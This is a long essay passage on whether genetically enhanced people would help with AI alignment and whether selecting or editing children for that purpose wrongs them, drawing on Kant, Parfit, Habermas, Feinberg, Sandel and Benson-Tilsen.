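The critics' best evidence is that almost none of the very intelligent people alive today work on AI risk. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* made this point, assuming their own IQ was 145 and estimating that about 11 million people have a higher one, including the mathematician Terence Tao. Ten years earlier, the explanation could have been that these people had never thought about AI. Now it is more likely that "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little for humanity's main weakness and might create new and harder problems.

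Surviving copies of the comment are unsigned, but Dai very probably wrote it. His essay gives a similar estimate of his own IQ, and like the commenter, he came from cryptography research. An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum describes his preferred plan as an AI pause combined with human intelligence enhancement. Dai wrote there that he had recently concluded that "humans are really terrible at strategy".

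Commenters in the thread revised the figure of 11 million downward. It assumes a world mean IQ of 100 and an SD of 15, which puts 145 three SDs above the mean and about 1 person in 740 above 145. Another reader objected that test makers set the mean at 100 using the richest and healthiest countries. With a world mean of 90, 145 is 3.67 SDs above the mean, and only about 1 person in 8,100 exceeds it, or roughly a million people. The commenter then had AI chatbots redo the calculation region by region and got 7.5 million, with 6.1 million of them in East Asia. Slightly lower assumptions about China cut the East Asian figure to between 4.5 and 5.5 million. The objector had already warned that Chinese averages may come from selective testing in cities such as Shanghai and Beijing. The true number could be anywhere from one million to several million, and nobody in the thread had good enough data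 to narrow it down.

This correction doesn't defeat the argument, because even a million people is a lot. A more serious weakness is that almost nobody at any level of intelligence works on AI risk, so the fact that almost none of these people do is weak evidence about whether intelligence makes people more likely to. If 1 in 10,000 people above the cut-off worked on it, and 1 in 10 million of everyone else, "almost none" would still describe the first group, even though they would be a thousand times as likely to do the work. Learning how intelligence affects motive would require comparing the two rates, and the thread gives neither.

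Very intelligent people might also stay away from alignment work for several reasons. Some haven't looked closely at the arguments. Much of the debate takes place on English-language forums, and most very intelligent people live in East Asia if the regional estimate is even roughly right. Others have looked at the arguments and disagree. Still others, like the young Dai, may expect someone else to do the work. More intelligence might change the minds of some who disagree, but it would do little to move those who expect someone else to do it.

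High intelligence and years of public warnings are not enough to bring most able people into alignment work. Evidence from the present population does not support assuming that even a tenth of an enhanced generation would take it up.

Benson-Tilsen answered that such competence needs unknown traits as well as intelligence, like other rare abilities such as solving deep philosophical problems or organising large groups. A reply under Dai's essay uses two imaginary therapists to illustrate how intelligence might make up for a missing trait. One has an IQ of 130 and a great gift for following what a client is feeling. The other has less of this gift but an IQ of 155, and does equally well by thinking of more explanations and revising them faster. Benson-Tilsen also concluded that giving enhanced children good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture, which no genetic method supplies, would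 be very valuable.

Dai is less sure that intelligence can make up the difference. He attributes much of his own success to the habit of doubting his ideas, which he learned from cryptography, and to having no employer whose views he had to share. He thinks overconfidence and institutional pressure can delay important conclusions by years or decades, even among people much more intelligent than he is. This is his own account of his strengths, and he admits that luck could explain them. It is still relevant because an enhanced researcher employed by an AI company would face the same institutional pressure.

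*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) similarly treats the large number of people who don't refuse capabilities work as a sign of poor strategy. One reader disagreed, writing that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but cannot coordinate the rest of the world. If so, enhanced people might see the danger and still be unable to do much about it. The commenter under *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* made the related point that the most intelligent people rarely run countries or companies, and that a few thousand new geniuses wouldn't change that.

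### What would make enhanced people a net loss

It is one thing for help to be unreliable and another for enhanced people to make matters worse. Let $N_A$ and $N_C$ be the numbers of people who would work on alignment and capabilities anyway, $E_A$ and $E_C$ the numbers of enhanced people who join each field, and $q_A$ and $q_C$ the number of ordinary researchers that one enhanced person is worth there. If progress is proportional to the work people put in, capabilities speeds up more than alignment when

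$$\frac{q_C E_C}{N_C} > \frac{q_A E_A}{N_A}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on alignment, and that an enhanced person is worth ten ordinary researchers in either field. If 2,000 enhanced people join capabilities and 100 join alignment, both fields go twice as fast. Their relative speed doesn't change, even though enhanced people preferred capabilities by twenty to one. If 300 join alignment instead of 100, that field goes four times as fast, although enhanced people still prefer capabilities by almost seven to one. Alignment is the smaller field, so each recruit speeds it up by a larger proportion.

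Even though most gifted people who work on AI now build it, adding enhanced people would therefore worsen alignment's chances in the race only if they favoured capabilities even more heavily than today's researchers do, or were comparatively more useful there. The worries about early adopters, persecution and recruitment are reasons to expect them to favour capabilities more heavily. They could be comparatively more useful there because alignment has a shortage of useful experiments and needs traits other than intelligence. If extra alignment researchers mostly duplicate one another's work, $q_A$ is low and alignment loses the advantage of being a small field.

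Equal speedups can also cause a loss if safety depends on something that intelligence doesn't accelerate. If AGI is 30 years away without enhanced people, and politicians need 20 years to agree on and enforce a ban, the ban comes in time. But if enhanced people double the speed of capabilities research and do nothing for the politics, AGI arrives after 15 years, five years before the ban. The whole generation would be a net loss only if this harm exceeded whatever its doctors, diplomats and security experts did to make AGI less tempting or a ban easier to enforce.

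This second route to a loss seems more plausible than the first because it requires no unusual motives. Enhanced people would only have to choose the same careers as able people do today, while governments moved at their usual speed. The case against relying on them is therefore strongest if there is no pause on AI development. A ban on large training runs would remove most of the money behind Red research before the children chose their careers. Blue research would remain, and although it pays less, it may be the work that very intelligent people enjoy most.

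## Whether having a child for a purpose treats the child as a mere means

Even if enhanced people would help with alignment, it might be wrong to create them for that reason. Imagine a couple who did not plan to have children. They come to believe that AI threatens humanity, so they go through IVF, implant the embryo with the highest predicted IQ and hope the child will become an alignment researcher. An obvious objection is that they are using their child. This objection goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Philosophers call this principle the formula of humanity.

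Kant objected to using people *merely* as a means, which leaves room for using them in acceptable ways. As Samuel Kerstein explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, customers use waiters to get food and waiters use customers to get tips, and neither does anything wrong. On one definition he discusses, we use someone if we intentionally do something to or with them to achieve an aim, and intend their presence or participation to help. By that definition, the couple will be using their child once the child exists, but so are parents who have a second child to keep the first one company. Kant's objection applies to the couple only if they use the child merely as a means, and philosophers disagree about what "merely" adds.

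### Consent, shared aims and attitudes

Onora O'Neill suggests that we use people merely as a means if they cannot consent, meaning that they have no chance to prevent the use by refusing. A mugger's victim has no such chance, but neither does anyone at their own conception, so by this test all parents who have a child for any purpose would be using the child merely as a means. In a similar counterexample from Kerstein, a collapsed jogger cannot consent to resuscitation, but a passerby who gives it does nothing wrong.

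Pauline Kleingeld looks at the user's principles instead. In her view, we treat someone merely as a means if we use them without holding, as a principle, that we may do so only with their actual consent. The use the couple have in mind is a career, and by the time it starts the child will be an adult who can say no. If the couple would accept a refusal on principle, and not just because they couldn't prevent it, they meet Kleingeld's condition for the career. They can't meet it for the choice of embryo, but some philosophers make an exception for anyone who is not competent to consent.

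Other tests depend on whether the child could share the parents' aim. On one version, people cannot share an aim if achieving it would defeat an aim of their own that they would refuse to give up. A daughter who is fascinated by alignment could share her parents' aim that she work on it, but one who is determined to be a cellist could not. When the parents choose the embryo, they cannot know which daughter they will have, and if she is determined to be a cellist, they will have to drop the plan or treat her merely as a means.

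Derek Parfit took "merely" more literally, suggesting that we treat people merely as a means if we regard them as tools, ignore their well-being and moral claims, and are willing to treat them in whatever way works best. Few parents regard their children this way. Parfit also thought that this attitude doesn't always make an act wrong. A gangster who regards a barista as a tool for getting coffee does nothing wrong when he buys the coffee.

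Kant believed that his rule had no exceptions. Some philosophers think that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if using one person without consent would save a million people from nuclear war. The same argument is weaker as a defense of having a child to help stop AI from killing everyone, because nobody can know that a particular child will make the difference. GeneSmith and kman don't expect their plan to matter in most futures, and where it did, any one child would be one of many.

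### Motive, upbringing and plan

Three possible wrongs are easily confused: the couple's motive for conceiving, the way they raise the child, and a wider plan that relies on such children.

Upbringing is the easiest to judge. Parents who fill a boy's childhood with mathematics and turn cold when he prefers cooking are wronging him, whether they had him for a specific purpose or for ordinary reasons.

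It is harder to judge whether motives matter. Lecce and Magnusson, in *Do Motives Matter?*, distinguish several ways in which they might. A motive might predict how the child's life will go, help to justify exposing someone to life's hardships without their consent, or express an attitude to children that other people have reason to condemn. The couple's hope is not strong evidence of how they will behave, since hopeful parents can be relaxed or overbearing.

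A bad motive might also have no effect. Suppose the parents secretly decide to pay for university only if their daughter studies computer science, but she wants to study it anyway and never finds out. Kerstein describes a salesman who threatens to reveal a colleague's sexuality unless she gives him some sales leads. She thinks he is joking, and gives him the leads because company policy entitles him to them. Some philosophers say he has wronged her without harming her, and others say he has only shown a bad attitude. The parents seem to be in the same position. If the daughter found out, she could reasonably resent the condition, but it would be hard to name anything they had done to her.

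A movement or a government could also wrong enhanced people by planning a generation of them as researchers, even if every parent involved was kind. Sponsors who had paid for that generation would be tempted to pressure them if too few volunteered. Conversely, a couple can have a purely strategic motive without being part of any such plan.

### The non-identity problem

The couple might reply that their child has nothing to complain about, because the child would never have existed without their worries about AI. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Melinda Roberts describes Parfit's example of a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. It seems she should wait until she can be a better mother, but if she waits, a different egg will produce a different child. Her actual child has a hard start but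 a life worth living, and could not have had a better start by being born later.

This is a problem because many people believe, in Parfit's phrase, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If the girl's decision is not bad for her child or for anyone else, it apparently isn't wrong. Gregory Kavka gives an example closer to the case of the alignment couple. For $50,000, a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is still worth living, and without the contract this child would almost certainly not have existed. By the same reasoning, the couple have done nothing wrong, which is very hard to believe.

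Embryo selection fits this pattern well. If a couple have ten embryos and implant number seven because of its score, choosing number three instead would have produced a different child rather than given the seventh a different life. Prusak (2010) observes in *What Are Parents For?* that bioethicists often use this reasoning to defend parents' right to have whatever children they want.

Roberts has a reply that works for some cases. She compares a person's chances of existing under each option, as they stood just before the decision. Kavka's couple could not have predicted which child they would conceive, so any particular child's chance of existing was equally tiny with or without the contract. The child could therefore have existed without being a slave, and the contract did make things worse for him or her. A similar argument applies to the decision to test embryos for IQ. Before anyone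 sees the scores, each of ten embryos has about a one-in-ten chance of being implanted, with or without the test. Once the couple have seen the scores, though, their choice between embryos determines who will exist, and the argument no longer helps.

The non-identity problem applies only to the decision to have the child. After the birth, the parents can treat that same child better or worse. Kavka's couple could still refuse to hand over the baby, and the alignment couple could still stop pushing a reluctant teenager towards computer science.

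Editing is less clear because its effect on which child is born depends on when it is done. If a doctor changes a few genes in an embryo and then implants it, the resulting child is arguably the one who would have been born anyway. If the edit caused epilepsy, that child could say it harmed them in the ordinary sense. Hanser describes a doctor who could edit a single sperm to remove a genetic defect before using it in IVF. If the couple declined, they would almost certainly conceive with another sperm and have a different child.

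The backup plan makes identity even harder to settle, because it requires hundreds of edits in stem cells that multiply in a dish. If the cells came from an embryo, a laboratory could grow several children from them. These children would be different people, so they could not all be the person that embryo would have become. Edited children may therefore have a stronger complaint about botched edits than selected children have about selection, but how much stronger depends on the method.

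### Wronging without harming

Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong without being worse for anybody, and that the girl should have waited because a child born later would have had a better life. This reasoning doesn't help a critic of the alignment couple, because if their child is likely to be as happy as any other and might help prevent a catastrophe, the world is no worse for having that child instead of a different one. To show that the couple wrong *the child*, a critic has to explain how an act can wrong people without leaving them worse off.

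One explanation appeals to rights. James Woodward used the example of a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a plane ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The agent has saved Smith's life but has still violated his right to fair treatment. David Velleman thinks children also have a right to be created with due consideration for their humanity, and that a child who is glad to be alive has not given up this right. In *Beyond Price*, he denies that life is a gift and argues that it is wrong to create children who will be cut off from half of their ancestry.

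Velleman sees life as a predicament for which parents have to equip their children. The couple could answer that high intelligence equips a child well. They would find it harder to answer him if they expected their child to be lonely or persecuted as one of the first enhanced people, and had the child anyway because of AI.

Parfit objected that people who don't regret the decision that created them may in effect have waived the right. The appeal to rights may also condemn too many parents. An enslaved couple who cannot escape, and whose child is certain to be a slave, would violate the child's right by having it, yet it seems harsh to call them wrongdoers. Some philosophers therefore say that the wrong in Kavka's case is exploitation, since his couple profit unfairly from their child's slavery and the enslaved couple do not. The alignment couple are not obviously exploiting anyone by hoping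 that their child will help prevent a disaster that threatens the child too. They would be exploiting the child if they made it give up the life it wanted.

David Wasserman judges parents by their reasons. In *Harms to Future People and Procreative Intentions* (2009), he compares two couples who could avoid having a mildly cognitively impaired child by waiting a year. One couple goes ahead because waiting would cost them income. The other wants a child with the impairment because they are close to their own impaired parents and feel an affinity with people like them. Wasserman thinks the first couple's child has more reason for resentment, because that child's difficulties are a side effect of the parents' insensitivity, while the second couple's child exists partly because the parents wanted a child like that.

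Wasserman holds that people can complain against their parents if their lives are harder than those of other children the parents might have had, and the parents acted from purely selfish or ulterior motives. Preventing an AI catastrophe is an ulterior motive, though an unselfish one. But an enhanced child may not have a harder life than the alternative child. Lecce and Magnusson also quote Wasserman as requiring only that giving the child a good life be *part* of the parents' reason, so a couple who want their child to flourish and also hope the child will become an alignment researcher would meet this requirement.

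Wasserman extends this to policymakers. He imagines that humanity is becoming infertile and that the only way to have one more generation will also cause a nuclear accident that painlessly kills that generation at 35. He expects most people to find this acceptable, since the generation would otherwise never exist. But if the policymakers could have used a safer method and refused to bear the cost, he would condemn them, even though the safer method would have produced different people. Similarly, a sponsor who paid for hundreds of edits but not for proper safety checks would wrong the children, even if none of them would have existed under a more careful programme.

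### Heirs, farmhands and company

People have always had children for reasons of their own, such as wanting heirs, help on the farm or someone to look after them in old age. Lecce and Magnusson add passing on one's genes, keeping a religion or nation going, obeying God, giving an existing child a sibling, and giving one's parents a grandchild. If mixed motives were enough to wrong a child, a large share of humanity would have been wronged by their parents.

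This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that parents must have no purpose except the child's own good. It doesn't show that every traditional purpose was acceptable, since some farmers' children had to work when they should have been in school. The alignment couple also choose an embryo for its score, whereas a farmer who wanted a farmhand had to take whichever child came. Their child might feel that another embryo would have taken his or her place if the scores had been different.

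Kamm (2012) argues in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring* that even if everyone else cared about you only for your genes and the traits they produce, your right to life and respect would be as strong as anyone's, because you are not replaceable to yourself. The couple's motive could therefore hurt or insult their child, but it could not make the child worth less.

Suppose the couple fall in love with the baby and hardly think about AI again. Whether this puts things right depends on why motives matter. If a motive matters because it predicts bad treatment, the prediction has failed and the objection no longer applies. If parents need a good reason at the time they conceive, later love can't provide one. Christine Overall thinks the reason has to be the mutual love of parent and child, which this couple were not seeking. But parents have no reason for an unplanned pregnancy, and few of us think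 they are still wronging the child if they come to love it. Later love seems to make up for a poor motive about as well as it makes up for having none.

Parents can love a daughter and still treat her badly, for example by telling her every week that humanity needs her. A better test of how they treat her is whether she can refuse the career without losing their affection or support. Good motives don't guarantee that parents will pass this test, and the couple can pass it even if their original motive was entirely strategic.

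Lawmakers have even less reason to examine parents' motives. Lecce and Magnusson argue that a state should ignore motives unless they reliably predict injustice, such as a violation of the child's rights. By that standard, a clinic could not turn the couple away for hoping their child would work on AI alignment, but a government could forbid a contract that promised the child's labour.

### The argument over "superbabies"

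A reader of *How to Make Superbabies*, who did not oppose all genetic engineering, objected to GeneSmith that many rounds of editing would produce a child "whose purpose is to fulfill the parameters of their human designers". The reader thought that so much effort to meet a specification would show a lack of belief in the child's own worth, and that the child would be able to tell. Later, when deciding between graduate school, acting and repairing bicycles, the child would feel the designers' influence, "like an overbearing parent in every cell". The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had a related worry that such people might not see their lives as their own.

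GeneSmith answered that whether parents see children this way depends much more on culture than on technology. Some parents already pursue very specific goals for their children, often without success, and gene editing is too crude to do much better. The reader's argument would also condemn tutoring and medicine, which can take tremendous effort, yet parents who work extra shifts to pay for a better school are showing love for their child.

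This is convincing about effort, but the reader's complaint was about purpose, and all of GeneSmith's examples are of parents who act for their child's benefit. In the opening of *How to Make Superbabies*, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) reposted, GeneSmith and kman promise children who would live decades longer and rarely suffer from depression. Later, they present the same children as humanity's backup plan. The comparison with tutoring applies to the first purpose but not the second, because parents don't commonly hire tutors so that their children can save everyone else.

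Benson-Tilsen took a position between them. He thought the benefits were far too large to give up, but agreed that treating children as objects was a serious concern. He told GeneSmith that "superbabies" was a "mildly toxic term" because it makes children sound like a product and suggests that there is a single scale of better and worse people. GeneSmith replied to the original critic that "super" described abilities and health, not moral worth. Benson-Tilsen advised telling parents how uncertain the scores are, how much remains up to chance, and how to raise children well whatever their genes. This would help the children more than changing the term, since parents who expect a genius are more likely to be disappointed.

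### Benson-Tilsen's objection to collective goals

Benson-Tilsen has a further difficulty, because he opposes directing other people's reproduction for a social purpose. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he suggests that eugenicists, whose politics ranged from socialist to reactionary, all believed that some traits are good and others bad, that these traits matter to everyone, and that "we" should therefore make sure children are born with the good ones. He accepts that some traits are good, including intelligence and kindness, but rejects the conclusion that anyone may decide on them for other people's children. He thinks parents should choose, as stewards for a child who can't yet do so, and that people should not pool their goals for reproduction into collective ones "unless absolutely necessary".

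He also warns against collectivism, which he defines broadly enough to include pursuing goals that are supposedly good for all of humanity, present and future. Raising more intelligent people to reduce existential risk looks like such a goal. He points out that a benefit to all of society can seem to outweigh any one person's autonomy, and few benefits are larger than preventing extinction.

Benson-Tilsen's answer is the motivational firewall, which separates his own reasons from those of parents. The distinction is real, since someone can found a library hoping it will produce scientists and still let readers choose their own books. He also appears to be sincere, as he has written that deaf parents should be free to choose a deaf child even though he thinks deafness has substantial disadvantages.

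The firewall does less to restrain the technology's developers, who have to decide which traits to study first and which tests to subsidise. A developer who hopes for a far more intelligent generation has a reason to put intelligence ahead of back pain, and parents can choose only from what is available.

The exception for absolute necessity is more worrying. Someone who believed, as Benson-Tilsen did in 2024, that humanity has no other way forward could easily conclude that a collective goal had become necessary and that parents and children owed it their cooperation. Benson-Tilsen does not conclude this, but other people could use the exception that way, and they would be more tempted to do so the more they feared AI.

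## Whether choosing a child's genes limits the child's freedom to choose a life

Suppose the couple who want an alignment researcher are good parents, and their daughter can refuse the career without losing their affection. She might still object that they chose her genes with that career in mind and that she can't undo their choice. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) made the best-known case that such a choice damages a person's freedom, however well the parents behave afterwards.

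### Sharing the authorship of a life

Habermas thinks that to feel free, a person must see themselves as the sole author of their life. We don't choose the circumstances we start from, but as adults we can usually take responsibility for what we make of them, and he thinks we need this sense of authorship to do so.

A strict upbringing doesn't rule out the freedom to choose a life, because parents raise a child by talking to it. They have reasons for their demands, and a child too young to judge those reasons can examine them later and break away, sometimes with a therapist's help. Genes haven't ruled it out either, because until now nobody has chosen them. A man with no ear for music may regret it, but he isn't living out anyone else's wishes.

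Once parents choose genes to suit their own preferences, he argues, neither of these things is true. The daughter learns that someone else's intentions helped set her starting point, and she can't respond to them as she could to a demand. She can argue with her father about piano lessons and stop going, but winning an argument about her genes wouldn't change them. She therefore must share authorship of her life with the people who designed her. She also loses a kind of equality with them. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents, but she can never change places with her designers.

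Habermas thinks the harm is to how the child sees herself, and that it arises only if she knows her parents chose her genes and rejects their intention. A girl who loves mathematics and is glad of her talent has lost nothing. He doesn't claim that the parents violate the child's rights or that other people would treat her as inferior. But parents can't know in advance how their child will react, so he would allow only interventions to which they can reasonably presume the child's consent, such as preventing a terrible disease. He doesn't think keeping the choice secret would solve the problem, since that would add deception to it.

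The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy could not see why the source of the genes should matter, since no one chooses their own genome, whether it came from a clinic or from their mother's choice of partner. Habermas replied that when someone chooses a child's genes, that person becomes answerable for the choice. A daughter who wants to be a musician can demand to know why her parents picked a talent for mathematics. But he added that once the technology exists, children can also hold their parents responsible for leaving everything to chance. This seems to me a serious problem for him, because parents who refuse to choose have then also made a choice that their child may resent.

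Habermas's argument also fits editing better than the embryo selection that clinics sell, because of the non-identity problem. A daughter whose parents selected her embryo can't wish for different genes without wishing that a sibling had been born instead of her. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, raised a similar objection using the choice of a child's sex. Habermas answered that other people can criticise a choice even when the person it produced cannot. He may be right, but that criticism no longer depends on how the daughter feels about her life.

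"Programming" is also a strong word for a gain of about six IQ points. The argument depends on a prediction about how people will feel, which nobody can test until children selected for intelligence have grown up.

### The right to an open future

In 1980, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future. Darby (2013) explains in *The child's right to an open future* that this is one of the "rights in trust", which children can't exercise until they mature. A six-year-old can't choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate the right to choose one by closing off the options before the child grows up.

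The usual test case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 US Supreme Court case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, but Amish parents refused to send theirs after the eighth grade, at about 14, because they believed that high school taught competitiveness and worldly ambition and would draw the children away from the community. The Court ruled for the parents on grounds of religious freedom. Justice William O. Douglas objected that it should have considered what the children wanted, and Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, treats the case as one in which a 15-year-old was denied the right to decide her own education. Feinberg worried that a boy schooled only for Amish life might make a good farmer but would find it very hard to become a doctor or an engineer.

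The case also shows why openness is difficult to define. Two more years of high school would have made the child more able to become an engineer but, if the parents were right, less likely to stay Amish. The philosopher Claudia Mills has argued that nobody can keep every future open. A child whose family moves to a city for its orchestra can't also grow up on a farm, and a child who trains every day as a gymnast has less time for the violin. Parents can at most keep a reasonable range of lives available.

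Davis (1997), in *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, extended the lessons of *Yoder* well beyond schooling and later applied them to genetics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), she thinks it wrong to try to conceive a deaf child, even though deaf people can flourish, because the child will have fewer options. Ronald Green, a bioethicist, rejects the language of an open future. He thinks parents may shape a child partly for their own reasons, much as gardeners do, and that parents who choose genes for athleticism still leave the child's future open enough. *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* observes that philosophers are far from agreeing on how genetic selection might threaten the right to an open future.

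Gregg (2021), in *Regulating genetic engineering guided by human dignity, not genetic essentialism*, accepts that edited people can only react to what others have already done to them. But he thinks the present generation can hold their future autonomy in trust, and that some editing would serve that autonomy, as preventive medicine does. This idea of a trust can count in favour of a genetic choice, unlike Habermas's argument.

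### Whether intelligence is useful in any life

*From Chance to Choice*, by Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Dan Wikler, describes some traits as general-purpose means, which help with nearly any plan of life. If intelligence is one of them, selecting for it gives a child more options.

A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose each career $j$ demands at least a level $t_j$ of some ability. A person with ability $x$ can then enter the careers in the set

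$$\{\,j : t_j \le x\,\}$$

Raising $x$ can add careers to this set but can't remove any. Temperament usually works differently, because a trait may be too strong for a career as well as too weak. A very cautious person might make a good safety inspector but a poor stuntman. Making a child more cautious therefore opens some careers and closes others.

Habermas largely agrees that the danger of prescribing an identity is lower for intelligence or memory than for dispositions such as docility. But he doubts that parents can know whether even greater intelligence or a better memory will benefit their particular child. Someone who can't forget anything may suffer for it, and a very intelligent child may attract envy or become ceaselessly ambitious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nicholas Agar similarly questions whether an IQ of about 160 is obviously better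 for a child than a more moderate one, which might bring greater social opportunities and more freedom overall.

The model leaves out happiness, because being able to do a job is different from being happy in it. Doubt about the child's happiness hardly matters for a gain of six points, but it matters much more for children seven SDs above the mean, since nobody knows what such a life would be like. Some of the benefit of intelligence is also competitive, so if everyone's children become equally better at entrance exams, no more of them get in.

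Liberal states don't leave basic schooling and health care entirely to parents, because children need them for whatever life they later choose. The legal scholar Dov Fox argued that if safe genetic enhancement of intelligence is just as useful, the same reasoning would justify making it compulsory. He took this as a reason to doubt the liberal theory behind the argument that parents may choose general-purpose traits for their children.

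One answer to Fox's challenge is that selection requires IVF, which is expensive and physically demanding for women, so requiring people to use it would be far more intrusive than requiring children to attend school. That is a good reason against compulsion, but it would weaken if IVF became cheaper and easier to undergo. The challenge is especially awkward for the backup plan, because a government frightened of AI could require enhancement and say it was only protecting the children's options.

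### Sandel and the wish for control

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the parents' wish for mastery rather than to any loss of the child's autonomy. He points out that children never choose their own genes, with or without enhancement. He thinks parents should be open to what is "unbidden", a word he takes from the theologian William May, and should love whatever child arrives. Some parents already manage their children's lives with tutors and constant lessons, and he expects genetic choice to make this worse by encouraging them to treat a child as something to perfect.

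Buchanan replies that medicine also tries to master nature, and that we can beware of arrogance without giving up the technology. Other defenders compare choosing genes to paying for lessons, as GeneSmith did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers critics of this comparison, who answer that a teacher works with a particular child for years and can respond to what the child is like, while someone choosing an embryo has only a score.

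This difference is real, but it doesn't always favour upbringing, because parents can ignore what a child tells them. Sandel's worry is most convincing when parents both choose a child's genes and direct the child's upbringing. A couple who have spent tens of thousands of dollars on a promising embryo may find it harder to accept that their son wants to be a plumber.

### Benson-Tilsen's answers

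Benson-Tilsen calls his goal "genomic emancipation". He wants parents to be able to give their children better health and greater abilities from the start of life, and he has replied to several philosophers who feared the opposite result.

His answer to Habermas is that the children can object to their parents' choices when they are older. If many of them say that a certain genetic choice harmed them or closed off a life they wanted, society should probably restrict that choice for the next generation. Children also have a right to learn what their parents chose, and he thinks they can take charge of later genetic decisions in this way. This would be a valuable safeguard for later children, but it doesn't really answer Habermas's complaint about what parents do to their own child, because she keeps the genes she objected to.

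C. S. Lewis feared in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that humanity's conquest of nature would end with one generation shaping all later ones to suit its whims. Benson-Tilsen replies that one generation need not gain power at another's expense, and that people can use their power to make their children freer. He thinks parents don't really want their children to follow a specific life plan. He also doubts that anyone could breed people to be permanently docile, since genes only partly determine such traits and much variation would remain.

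That last point is reassuring about today's methods, but the backup plan needs much stronger ones. He could reasonably answer that methods strong enough to raise average intelligence wouldn't necessarily determine anyone's values. But if researchers learned which genes to target, those methods could still give a government more control over temperament than Lewis's critics now imagine.

He replies to Sandel that once parents have made their choice, they should care about the whole child and pay no special attention to the traits they chose. He adds that a more capable child will surprise them more. This is good advice, but it is uncomfortable for anyone who wants alignment researchers, because one of the surprises may be that the child has no interest in alignment.

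### Parents choose, and the child has no vote

In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen proposes that parents should have a legal right to choose their children's genomes. He says he knows almost nothing about law and expects to change his mind about parts of the proposal. The right would protect parents from the state, but he says a legal choice can still be immoral. Clinics could refuse some requests.

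Two of its protections are directly relevant to the alignment couple. "Altruistic liberty" covers well-informed choices meant to produce a child who will benefit others, such as one more likely to contribute to important scientific advances. "Non-intervention liberty" gives parents a very strong right not to use the technology, so a government could not compel them to use it even if Fox were right about where liberal reasoning leads.

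A third, "propagative liberty", would let parents pass on their own traits, including a political or religious leaning. This could give parents more influence than the Amish parents in *Yoder* had. Those parents could keep their children out of high school, but they could not choose genes that would make their children more inclined to believe.

A future child can't take part in choosing its genes, because it doesn't exist yet. Benson-Tilsen relies on grown children's complaints to correct mistakes, so he would let the state ban selecting traits, such as extreme obedience, that would leave a child permanently unable to communicate its state of mind. The state could also ban choices that were clearly very unsafe or that removed a core part of human nature.

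These exceptions don't cover a child whose parents had made it somewhat more compliant, who could still speak but might be less likely to complain. In a discussion with Benson-Tilsen, one critic gave the example of conservative parents who choose high conformity and social anxiety so that their daughter will keep the family's values. The critic was happy for parents to increase intelligence, which would help a child pursue whatever she came to care about, but not to choose what she would care about. Benson-Tilsen agreed that parents shouldn't micromanage a child's preferences, but added that the line is blurry, since being somewhat braver than average would help with most life plans.

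### Three couples who want an alignment researcher

One couple might choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ and then raise their daughter much as their neighbours raise their children. Another couple might select for a trait they associate with safety work, such as caution. A third might screen their embryos only for disease but plan their son's whole childhood around a career in alignment.

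The first couple probably close off very few of their daughter's options. She can do nearly everything she could have done with a slightly lower IQ, and perhaps some things she couldn't have. On Feinberg's view, it makes no difference whether they hoped for a researcher or just a clever child, since the embryo and her options are the same. It does matter to Habermas, because he thinks the intention behind the choice could disturb her.

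Clinics can't yet select for temperament with any useful accuracy. Suppose a score accounted for 5% of the variation in caution. By the formula used earlier for IQ, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would be about 0.24 SDs more cautious than an average sibling. If the parents were average, the chance that their child would be more than one SD above the population mean in caution would rise from about 16% to 22%. So small a change would leave almost every kind of life open to the child. If editing could instead raise caution by three SDs, the chance would be about 98%, and the parents would have settled a large part of their child's character. The child might never object, because the change would also have affected what he or she wanted.

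With the methods available in 2026, the third couple narrow their child's options the most. A boy who spends every afternoon on mathematics misses friendships and skills that he may not be able to make up for later. Habermas discusses parents who drill a future tennis champion or soloist before the child is old enough to accept or refuse. He concedes that the results may be hard to tell apart from those of genetic programming, and concludes that such drilling is open to the same criticism. But the boy can resist the drilling while it is happening, whereas a girl whose parents edited her temperament could not resist the editing. If strong editing of temperament became possible, it could easily be the greater threat to a child's freedom.

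### What openness would cost the plan

Respecting a child's open future rules out the third couple's methods and any strong editing of temperament. Parents can still select for intelligence, and they can teach their children about AI and explain their own worries about it, as long as they don't require the children to take up the cause.

Respecting the children's freedom would reduce the number of alignment researchers per child. If, for example, 10% of children under pressure took up the work and only 1% of those left free did, a plan that respected their freedom would need ten times as many children to produce the same number of researchers. These invented percentages overstate the loss if reluctant researchers do poor work or leave as soon as they can. Benson-Tilsen's version of the plan would lose little because he never counted on steering anyone, but a sponsor relying on a handful of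 children could lose almost all the researchers it expected.

Leaving a child's options open may even help alignment, because nobody knows what kind of mind will be most useful to the field in thirty years. Frances Kamm objects to designing children because parents can't ask for good things they haven't imagined, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Before the Beatles existed, parents who wanted their child to be a composer would have had classical music in mind. Parents who choose a temperament for alignment research today are likewise guessing from the research they know, and the people who solve the problem may be very different from those now working on it.

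## Savior siblings, children conceived to help a sick brother or sister

Since 2000, parents have used IVF to have savior siblings, children selected as embryos so that their cells can treat a sick brother or sister. Like the couple who want an alignment researcher, these parents choose an embryo partly for what the child could do for someone else. Regulators, judges and philosophers have argued about these families for a quarter of a century, and the oldest savior siblings are now adults.

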